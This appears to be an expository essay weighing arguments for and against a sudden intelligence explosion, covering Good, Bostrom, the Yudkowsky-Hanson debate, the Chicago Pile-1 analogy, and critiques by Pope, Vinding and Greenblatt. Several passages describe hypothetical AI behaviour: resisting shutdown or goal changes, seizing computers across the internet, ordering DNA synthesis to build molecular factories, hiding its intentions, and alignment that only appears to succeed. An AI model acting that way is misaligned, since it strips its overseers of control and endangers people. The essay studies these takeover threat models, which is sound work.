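# A sudden uncontrolled reaction from advanced AI: why some researchers expect it, and the case against

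## What the two sides disagree about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical speed-up in AI progress that would compress years of advances into months or less. Recursive self-improvement would cause it, as AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does that research better. Researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it "takeoff". A fast takeoff would last days to months, and a slow one would last years. Takeoff would end with superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

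Some researchers expect a fast takeoff that goes very badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), state this view starkly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that one of their comparisons is with a nuclear reactor, where a reaction that feeds on itself can escalate faster than the operators can respond. Their opponents think AI will keep improving gradually. They also think a system trained on human writing picks up broad intuitions about what people mean and want, which make senseless conduct less likely even if they cover only some situations and have limited influence on the system's behavior.

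### From Good to Bostrom

Alan Turing expressed the idea as early as 1951, when he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, described how this might happen. Good (1962) imagined researchers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at much greater expense one with that of a human baby, and then, for a little more, "the baby Newton". They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

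Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the version of the argument that people still cite. If a machine far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity, it could also design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that most people who repeat this line leave out the condition. Good still favored building such a machine early, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on it.

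Good's argument doesn't specify how quickly machines would improve. A machine that can design a better machine might need a week to do it or thirty years, and the next improvement might be easier or much harder. Much of the later debate has been an attempt to settle these questions.

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated "foom", their word for very quick self-improvement by an AI, in a long series of blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky argued that the processes behind past improvements had stayed more or less fixed. Natural selection produced better and better animals while hardly changing as a process, and people built sciences with brains much the same as those of the first farmers. He thought an AI that could redesign itself would be different because each gain would feed back into whatever produced it, making past growth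 rates a poor guide. Hanson doubted this because tools have long helped to improve other tools without any small team getting far ahead of the rest of the world.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the argument to a wider public in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his chapter on speed, which turns on a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

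"Optimization power" is the effort put into making the system smarter, and "recalcitrance" is how strongly the problem resists that effort. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI neared human level, since success attracts money and talent. It would rise even faster after a point he called crossover, when the system does most of the work of improving itself. He saw no strong reason for recalcitrance to rise enough to cancel this, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likelier than a slow one. His labels differ from the ones common now. He used "fast" for minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years, and "slow" for decades or centuries. Two people who both expect a two-year takeoff can therefore disagree about whether to call it slow.

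The ratio is true by definition, so any conclusion drawn from it depends on the estimates of its two terms. The guide sets out Bostrom's reasoning in ten steps and finds it unconvincing. It most doubts the claim that heavy effort before crossover would either produce explosive growth by itself or bring crossover close.

### Three claims in one picture

The idea of a runaway AI combines the claims that the change will be sudden, that it will escape human control, and that the system will behave irrationally. Any one of these could be true while the others are false, but people tend to accept or reject all three together.

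A sudden change could stay under control, which is what Good had in mind when he wrote of a docile machine. In his 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom thought the last stretch from human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years". He also argued there that a superintelligence that began with a friendly top goal would keep it, since giving up a goal is a bad way of achieving it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, treats an explosion as possible and loss of control as a separate, uncertain risk.

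Humans could also lose control of AI slowly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that smarter-than-human AI could threaten human existence whether or not it came from rapid self-improvement. Companies and states that don't deploy a useful system fall behind those that do. Under this pressure, they might hand over one task after another for twenty years, with no sudden change in any single year, and then discover that they can't take the tasks back.

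Losing control does not require irrational behavior. One danger in Bostrom's 2003 essay is that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves. Such a system might behave sensibly, and exactly as its designers intended, while everyone else lost any say over the future.

Chatbots already behave irrationally. They state falsehoods with confidence, and Kraus mentions cases in which they encouraged delusional thinking. But these systems arrived over several years, and their operators can switch them off.

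The claims are logically separate, but they bear on one another. Speed makes loss of control more likely, because safety measures that work when there is time to test and repair them may fail when there is none. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar argument. They hold that an AI weak enough to test safely operates in a different regime from one strong enough to kill everyone, so we can learn little about the strong system from success with the weak one. Soares uses the phrase "sharp left turn" for the moment when a system's abilities carry over to new domains but its alignment does not. Kraus objects that they never make clear why the break between the two regimes should be so clean, and that without a clean break engineers could keep using each generation to help make the next one safe.

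The nuclear comparison illustrates only how a process can be sudden and hard to stop. A reactor has no goals, so anyone who thinks a runaway AI would also act irrationally needs another argument.

### Two meanings of "irrational"

The standard example of an AI that behaves senselessly is the paperclip maximiser from Bostrom's 2003 essay. A well-meaning team designing a superintelligence mistakenly gives it the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The superintelligence resists every attempt to change this goal and converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

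A machine that pursues an end people find absurd is in one sense highly irrational, but it makes no mistakes in pursuing that end, since each step serves it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that such a machine is possible. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for good plans works the same way whatever the plans are for.

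Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that this kind of skill is compatible with very odd preferences. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side on that, because the man could still plan with great intelligence to get what he prefers. The thesis concerns only which minds are possible, and leaves open which minds a given method of building AI will produce.

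In the other sense of "irrational", a system fails by its own standards. It might contradict itself, abandon a task halfway, undo its own work, or give a different answer each time someone asks the same question. Its actions would not consistently pursue any goal. Bostrom also allowed for some irrationality of this kind. He wrote in 2003 that artificial minds might make mistakes "not even the most hapless human would make", and in 2012 that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains.

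Most people who expect a runaway imagine an AI that efficiently pursues a strange goal. The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, attributed the danger to indifference rather than malice, because human survival takes scarce resources that an AI might use for other things. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine that seeks "the best, most efficient way to fulfill strange alien purposes".

A competent AI with an absurd goal poses different dangers from an AI that behaves inconsistently. The competent one, set on making as many paperclips as possible, for example, could hide its intentions and carry out a long plan. The inconsistent one could still bring down a power grid, but it would have trouble with any plan that required many steps in the right order. A chatbot's blunders are therefore poor evidence for the paperclip scenario, and they are also weak evidence against it unless there is some reason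 to think that more capable systems will keep blundering in the same way.

### How developers make today's models

Both sides appeal to the way AI companies now build their systems, which happens in two main stages.

The first is pretraining. Developers begin with a model, a mathematical structure containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program feeds it passages from an enormous collection of mostly human-written text, and the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After trillions of words, the model can plausibly continue a legal brief, an apology or a family quarrel. It could hardly do this without tracking, at least roughly, what the people in the text mean and want.

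Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as answering a question or repairing a faulty program. A human rater, another model or an automatic test scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to strengthen whatever behaviour earned a high score. The score measures only how well the attempt went and includes no instructions on how to do the task.

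No one writes a goal into the system at either stage. No one can read a goal off it afterwards either because, as Kraus puts it, nobody can stare at 500 billion numbers and understand what behaviours they encode. Yudkowsky and Soares build their case on the fact that such systems are "grown, not crafted". They argue that training rewards success, and that a system that reliably succeeds will act as though it wants things, much as a chess program acts as though it wants to protect its queen. The goals it ends up pursuing may have little to do with what its trainers intended. Evolution, for example, favoured humans who survived and reproduced, but humans ended up craving ice cream. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer who could halt it, inspect the results and try out clever test cases.

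The optimists start from pretraining, in which a language model learns from an immense record of human judgement before anyone rewards it for completing tasks. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, than one with human-like values. That view makes more sense if programmers have to specify the goal than if a model first learns from human writing. Bostrom allowed that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit the human's motives, though he warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A pretrained model is a much looser copy, if it is a copy at all. It predicts what people write, and a system can accurately predict what people want without being disposed to bring it about.

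The two sides largely agree about how models are trained but disagree about which stage of training affects their behaviour more. The balance between the stages is also changing. Chan and colleagues report that recent gains in mathematics and coding have relied on models learning from their own successful attempts, and that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace past 2028. If so, the good behaviour of models trained mostly by imitation may be a weaker guide to how their successors will behave.

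### Who holds which view in 2026

AI companies have not closed the self-improvement loop. In August 2026 people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). But parts of the loop were in place, and Anthropic said its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. People in the field now argue about what happens when AI does most AI research, and few still question whether it can contribute.

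Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates of this probability, known as "p(doom)". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at 0%. Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put it at about 50%, and Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put it close to 100%. These are guesses, so the exact figures mean little.

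Two positions fall between the extremes. Christiano believes that runaway self-improvement is possible, but according to Hastings-Woodhouse he thinks a slow ramp is more likely, with AI gradually becoming useful to AI research. His high estimate of the risk therefore doesn't depend on a sudden jump. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by contrast, treats an explosion as something to prepare for and aligned superintelligence as a real possibility. Its concern is that institutions will have too little time to address questions such as the rights of digital beings or the ownership of resources in space.

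Belief in some kind of explosion is common among working researchers. In a 2023 survey that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, 53% of machine learning researchers gave at least even odds to a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, since the interviewers sought out people who had written about AI self-improvement and only 25 of the 182 they invited agreed.

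Severin Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. This may be because learning about AI safety makes people more worried, but it could equally be because people who are already worried are more likely to read about it.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments made by guests on a long-running technology podcast. They then compared optimistic with pessimistic arguments to find the premises on which each pair split. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. The arguments people give in interviews may not be the reasons they hold their views, and the guests on one podcast are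 not a random sample. Still, the result is encouraging, because evidence can bear on causes and forecasts in a way that it often can't on values.

The study's worked example is the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They differ on whether many well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and on whether the historical pattern of countermeasures following threats applies when there may be no second chance. They also differ on whether AI capability will increase gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Four of their other disagreements follow from this question of speed and would disappear if the two men agreed on it.

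## The argument that AI could pass a threshold and improve itself explosively

People who expect a sudden takeoff don't usually deny that AI has so far improved in small steps, but they argue that small steps can carry a system over a threshold, after which it behaves quite differently. Their main physical example is Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942.

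### Chicago Pile-1

A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it, releasing more neutrons that may split other atoms. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of further splits that each split causes. If the factor is 0.99, a thousand splits lead to 990, then to about 980, and the reaction dies out. If it is 1.01, a thousand lead to 1,010, then to about 1,020, and the reaction grows for as long as the factor stays there. Adding more uranium raises the factor, because a neutron then has more chances to hit an atom before it escapes.

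Yudkowsky (2013) recounts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Fermi had calculated the pile would reach a factor of one between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team therefore inserted rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, while they laid the 57th. On December 2 they drew one rod out a little at a time. After each pull the neutron count climbed and then levelled off. In mid-afternoon Fermi asked for another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after a roughly 16,000-fold increase.

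The factor during those 28 minutes was 1.0006, and the reaction grew slowly because it depended on delayed neutrons. Most neutrons fly out at the instant an atom splits, but a little over 0.6% come later, when short-lived fragments of the atom break down. The factor for the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone was just under 0.995, too low to sustain the reaction, so it could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons appeared. If the team had raised the factor by another 0.65% or so, the prompt neutrons could have kept the reaction going by themselves. Yudkowsky gives the doubling time for a pile with a prompt factor of 1.0006 as a tenth of a second. At that rate the 16,000-fold rise would have taken less than a second and a half, and nobody could have pushed the rod back in time.

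Yudkowsky and Soares draw several lessons from this in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online material for their 2025 book. Someone who had tested only smaller heaps of bricks would have expected the next one to settle at a slightly higher level, as all the others had. Individual neutrons behaved the same way on both sides of the threshold. But a little more uranium moved the factor smoothly from just below one to just above it, and the reaction then kept growing instead of levelling off.

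They also answer the common reassurance that every self-reinforcing process eventually reaches a limit. In a short dialogue, Simplicio concludes from this that stacking the bricks must be safe. Salviati replies that a bullet's speed also has a limit, yet the bullet still pierces skin. An AI that improves itself would also reach a limit, but that limit could be far above human ability.

The most important lesson for Yudkowsky and Soares is that nobody got hurt because Fermi could calculate what the pile would do and used those calculations to decide when to stop. He had few of the precautions people now associate with safety. High-school dropouts stacked the bricks, there was no containment building, and a senior science official is said to have turned white when he heard about it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that inspectors and handbooks would have helped very little if nobody had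 understood the bricks.

### How well the comparison fits AI

In a 2013 footnote to his comparison with a nuclear pile, Yudkowsky wrote that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he meant only to start with a simple process before moving to a complicated one. People now often use the comparison as an argument, so it helps to check which parts apply to AI.

Fermi had a theory of neutrons and instruments that counted them, so he knew both that a threshold existed and where it was. AI researchers have no agreed unit for an improvement in AI, let alone a precise count of how many further improvements each one causes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this should make people more afraid. They argue that if leading scientists warn of a possible explosion and can't calculate when it would start, that is a reason to stop making AI more capable. This is sensible if a threshold exists, but the same ignorance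 leaves open whether there is one, and that is most of what people are arguing about.

The pile's factor also held steady while it ran, because 28 minutes of such weak fission used up almost none of the uranium. In AI research, the factor may fall, because each discovery leaves one fewer easy discovery to make. If the remaining ones get harder faster than the AI gets better at finding them, the factor will drop below one and the process will stop by itself. Reactor designers use a similar effect when they arrange the fuel so that overheating slows the reaction. The factor could also rise, because an AI that got better at research might find improvements nobody had counted on. The Castle Bravo bomb test similarly released three times the energy its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel was inert.

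It also matters which threshold is meant. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while people reinvested in science and technology, so human research already has, loosely speaking, a factor slightly above one. This resembles Fermi's slow doubling. The feared explosion corresponds to crossing the prompt threshold, which is a little higher, and the slow steps in AI progress, such as building a chip factory, correspond to the delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky uses the terms in much this way, calling an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly without waiting for new factories. Researchers can study the prompt threshold more easily than a mysterious threshold in intelligence, because they can ask whether an AI could do without each slow step.

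Comparing advanced AI to a nuclear pile makes the problem look too easy in one respect. Operators can stop a pile's reaction by inserting cadmium rods, but an AI with goals of its own might resist attempts to stop it.

### Fizzle or explode

In his December 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued for suddenness from the mathematics of feedback. Suppose an investor holds a bond and spends the interest. The total paid out grows in a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m the rate of return. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of gain depends on how much has already built up:

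dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)

Yudkowsky argued that an AI's improvements to itself could compound. He thought human progress was already roughly exponential, and that an AI able to redesign itself would add a further feedback loop. He expected this loop either to "peter out rapidly", as improvements failed to yield further improvements, or to "go FOOM", with the AI improving explosively. He thought a gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered about as likely as flying through a keyhole.

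Readers objected at once. One pointed out that m in the equation can take any value, so the possible speeds form a continuous range with no line between fast and slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could say that no mathematics would predict the course of a takeoff and still rule out a gradual one. He answered that nobody needs to predict an asteroid's exact path to estimate the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. He claimed only that an AI would probably not happen to improve at a speed people find comfortable. Most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for humans, and he expected most possible rates of self-improvement to be similarly far from the human pace.

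This reply assumes that the rate is random. But as a reader noted in the same thread, an AI's rate of progress starts near the human rate, because people do the early work of improving it and keep building its parts for some time after. The rate changes as people's share of the work shrinks, which could happen quickly or slowly. Growth also doesn't have to either fizzle or explode. It can fall behind exponential and still continue for a very long time at a shrinking percentage rate.

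The essay also describes other ways improvement could become sudden, which don't depend on the keyhole. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its plans would take fifty years. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents many more. Even if 10,000 times the hardware makes it only ten times faster, its plans would now take five years, and each later improvement would apply to a much larger system. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, which can push the pile past the critical point even though each neutron obeys the same laws as before. He also expected a jump once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

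The scenario in which an AI seizes extra hardware was more convincing in 2008, when he pictured an AI running on a modest cluster. Companies now build their leading models in enormous data centres, so such a model already uses much of the hardware it might otherwise have seized. It therefore has less to gain by stealing more, unless someone finds an algorithm that needs far less computing.

### Returns on cognitive investment

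By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking the question in economic terms. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more. He asked how much more thinking the AI gets back from each round of investment. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes three possible answers, using the multiplication factor as a metaphor.

A factor below one gives an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so the return on work might grow only as the logarithm of the amount of work. With base-ten logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 3. Adding those 3 units to the original 1,000 raises the return to only 3.0013, and another round barely changes it. In that case, engineers could build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it wasn't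 worth the cost, because a million such machines would achieve only a little more than a single one.

A factor slightly above one gives "intelligence combustion", which Yudkowsky described as roughly Hanson's position. In this scenario, AIs join an economy of billions of people, no single system contributes more than a small share of total progress, and growth speeds up smoothly as machines take over more of the thinking. Even this milder outcome would be drastic, since Hanson had predicted a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year.

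Yudkowsky defended the third possibility, the explosion, because an AI, unlike people, could use its gains to improve its own equivalent of a brain. In his scenario, the AI first rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the products to build molecular factories that make faster processors.

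Each stage of this scenario has to last long enough to make the next one possible. If the gains from better software run out too early, the AI has to wait for new chips. The laboratory stage also depends on the AI working out most of the biology in advance, with few rounds of trial and error. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have proved any of this. He warned that the three cases were points on a spectrum that combined several separate questions, and he asked for models precise enough for historical evidence to contradict them. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure directly how strong the feedback is.

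### The argument from human origins

The human species is the best historical evidence for a threshold in intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* A chimpanzee's brain and a human's contain the same main parts, and humans have no special engineering module that explains why they can go to the moon. The most obvious difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, with no sudden redesign, yet an enormous gap in ability opened quite quickly by evolutionary standards. If small improvements to the same machinery produced that gap, small improvements to AI might produce a similar one.

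The second part of the argument matters more to whether self-improvement would fizzle out. If each step up in intelligence needed ten times the effort of the last, evolution should have slowed drastically as it approached the human brain. Yudkowsky saw no sign of this. In 2008 he noted that hominid brains had grown about fivefold over five million years, and contrasted this with an AI that might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Still, he thought the comparison with chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, and acknowledged that it might not apply at all to systems that people design.

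Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the human leap in ability is not evidence that AI will make a similar one. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he attributes the human leap to people beginning to pass on what they learned. An animal passes on its genes, but most of what it learned is lost when it dies. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second for twenty years, or about 1.2 billion per generation, while evolution makes one. Once our ancestors could teach their children through culture, some of this learning began to accumulate. He estimates that even if only one part in ten thousand survived from each generation to the next, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

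On this account, the sudden jump came from removing a bottleneck that had wasted almost everything brains learned. AI training has no waste on that scale, because developers put most of their computing into training one large model and keep the result, rather than training billions of small ones and deleting them. Pope mentions a training method that originally used 10 to 40 times as much computing for an inner learning process as for the outer process that shaped it. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner process and got about the same performance. He concludes that human evolution shouldn't be used as evidence for a similar leap in AI, or even as an illustration of one.

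In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology. A civilisation can go from having neither to having some only once. He adds that the people who took this step had much the same brains as those who came before them, and that the gap between humans and chimpanzees widened over thousands of years of cultural change.

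Vinding also doubts that human ability spans such a narrow range that an improving AI would cross it almost immediately. Computers first beat novice chess players in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, four decades later and with about a million times more computing power. The best possible player might rate around 3,600 on the Elo scale used in chess, about 700 points above the best human, while a beginner rates about 2,500 points below the best human. But chess is a closed game with a limit on how well anyone can play, so it is better evidence of how long an AI might spend within the human range than of how far it could go beyond it.

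In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a good reply to Pope about how a fast takeoff could happen. Pope concedes two possible routes: AIs might do AI research, and they might gather new training data to teach themselves new skills. Mowshowitz says the first closely resembles people working out how to teach other people, and the second resembles parents and schools creating lessons for children. In Pope's own account, these human activities made culture take off.

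Mowshowitz is right that the mechanisms are alike, but Pope had already accepted a loose similarity. Pope's main argument was that AI has no gain available as large as the one humans got from culture, which preserved learning that had previously been lost with each generation. He expects both routes to produce smaller jumps than the human one, and he thinks developers could study them by experiment as they appear. He also expects AIs to need fresh data from each new field, just as human theorists do.

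Chimpanzees also learn from one another but have not built up a science, which is a further problem for Pope's explanation. Something about human brains made cumulative culture possible, and it may have been a fairly small change. If so, his explanation still involves a threshold, but in a different place. Current AI may also be losing some of what it learns. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that weak long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI back, and that something could "click" once developers fix this. If a million copies of a model could pool what they learned on the job, the change would resemble the one Pope attributes to culture. Companies already recover part of this learning when they train new models on the successful work of old ones, which leaves less to gain from pooling it.

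Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because language models had some knowledge of both from the start. They also say their wider case for catastrophe doesn't require a fast takeoff, only AI that keeps improving until it surpasses people. Speed matters to them because a threshold could leave little time to react, and they write that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to finish the trip.

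### Byrnes's "brain in a box"

Most recent arguments for an intelligence explosion assume that today's language models will do the research that improves them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, also expects a sudden takeoff, but he argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never reach superintelligence and that someone will eventually find a different algorithm that gets there surprisingly easily.

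He revives an old scenario in which a small team with modest computers builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. He himself estimates that this change would take between zero and two years. At the low end, it would happen during a single training run, within about a week.

His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has roughly a hundred million similar units, each with about six layers, and Byrnes regards it as one general learning algorithm repeated many times. The instructions for building it must fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to specify the rest of the body. Yet people used this same design, without modification, to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, so Byrnes concludes that a very powerful learning method remains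 undiscovered.

He thinks the method will need very little hardware. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train an AI of human ability from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing that went into the leading language model of 2022. He also thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a fast takeoff, puts that figure at millions of person-years.

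Byrnes expects so little work to remain because a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, and would therefore look like a toy for most of its development. Language models become useful early because they imitate people, but he thinks this also limits how far they can go. He compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Most of the engineering went into getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, and little more than extra training took it well beyond that. Developers of a brain-like system could then run the same algorithm faster, make it larger, copy it and let the copies share what they learned.

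None of this requires recursive self-improvement, which would only shorten an already short period. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be low, meaning that the system would take little effort to improve. Byrnes therefore thinks Yudkowsky has put too much weight on AI that does AI research, since a brain-like system will already be good at everything else by the time it is good at research. Byrnes expects that such a system would, by default, be indifferent to whether people live or die. If he is right about the hardware, tens of thousands of groups could build one, and governments that monitor large data centres would miss most of these groups.

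The most detailed objections came from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, in the comments. He expects weaker versions of any new algorithm to come first. People would run these on big clusters and combine them with language models long before anyone got superintelligence out of a gaming chip. He estimates that a much larger cluster would be automating big parts of AI research more than a year before that. Christiano has made a similar general case for continuity. Greenblatt also argues that a simple idea can take a long time to perfect. He says thirty pages could explain the core of a modern language model, but reaching today's models still took years.

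AlphaZero supports Byrnes's argument less than it first seems to. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in computing raised its skill by two to four standard deviations, measured against human Go players. At that rate, going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times more computing. A small team would notice a 300-fold increase in its computing bill. Go programs had also played within the human range for years before AlphaZero, partly by imitating human games.

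Byrnes replied that imitation would hinder a brain-like system. Alice would learn less by repeating what Bob said whenever a similar situation came up than by asking him what he meant. Byrnes compared language models to the older Go programs, decent players that a new method soon overtook. But Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies that language models would automate a good deal of human work before the new method arrives, which is hard to reconcile with superintelligence appearing in a world much like today's.

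Another commenter argued that because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at the time, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts, perhaps twenty, that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers might then find a few parts, build a mediocre AI, and need years to find the rest. Someone else replied that copying a finished machine is different from inventing it. The steam engine developed through many cruder engines that worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Both accounts seem possible, and nobody knows enough about the cortex to choose between them.

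The history of language models offers a partial test. One influential estimate held that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the main innovations by removing them from small models, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Byrnes builds on this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), arguing that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to roughly a factor of ten. That figure excludes the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and a correction to how developers balance model size against data. On this view, researchers soon get close to the best they can do with a given method. If the same held for a brain-like algorithm, no long series of refinements would slow its rise.

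Byrnes says that this isn't strong evidence, and it partly counts against his argument, which needs a new method that cuts computing a thousandfold even at small scale. The Transformer is the best recent example of a large saving from a new design, but its advantage over the older design grew with the size of the model. It helped most where people had the most hardware, whereas a team with one gaming chip would need a large saving on small models.

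Recent evidence also casts doubt on his premise that language models will stall. He expected them to remain everyday research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If Anthropic is right about how soon its model could automate AI research, language models may find the brain-like algorithm before people do. Byrnes considered this possibility in 2025 and said he wasn't sure he even cared, because he was concerned with what such an algorithm would do once anyone had it.

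## The argument that a highly capable AI would turn against its instructions

An AI could improve very quickly and still follow its instructions, so those who expect it to turn on its makers need a further argument. They usually argue that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, but that nearly any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If training makes systems more capable without reliably giving them the goals their makers intended, a system capable enough to act on those reasons might well do so.

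### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would not necessarily be kind. But a superintelligence that cared about people would be as consistent with the thesis as one that cared about making paperclips.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many of the same means are useful for very different goals. Suppose an AI's goal is to catalogue every species of beetle. It can't finish if someone switches it off, and it will finish sooner with more money and more computers. It also has a reason to resist anyone who wants to change its goal, since an AI that no longer cared about beetles would abandon the catalogue. It needn't value money or its own existence for their own sake to have these reasons, and an AI that wanted to write sonnets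 would have much the same ones.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument very strongly in 2008, in a passage that *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes to attack it. Omohundro wrote that without special precautions an AI will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". He thought this behavior would follow from the nature of goal-driven systems, even if nobody programmed it in.

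But an AI with a reason to seize power may have stronger reasons not to. The beetle cataloguer would benefit from a thousand stolen computers, but it might be caught and shut down for the theft, and the computers it has might be enough. Instrumental convergence therefore shows that extra power would be useful for most goals, not that seizing power would be the best plan. Seizing power is more likely to be the best plan if the AI is more capable, because it is less likely to get caught, or if its goal has no natural end, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

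Neither claim predicts which goals a trained system will have. If training reliably produced AIs that wanted to help people and accept their corrections, those AIs would still have a use for resources but would not want to take them by force.

### Soares's sharp left turn

In his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares argued that training would fail to produce such an AI, and that the failure would stay hidden until the system became very capable. He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs learn to pursue objectives that the staff describe in English. The AIs also let certain characters remove them from a game, which the staff take as a sign that they will accept shutdown. They stop strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and they answer moral dilemmas as well as other questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy.

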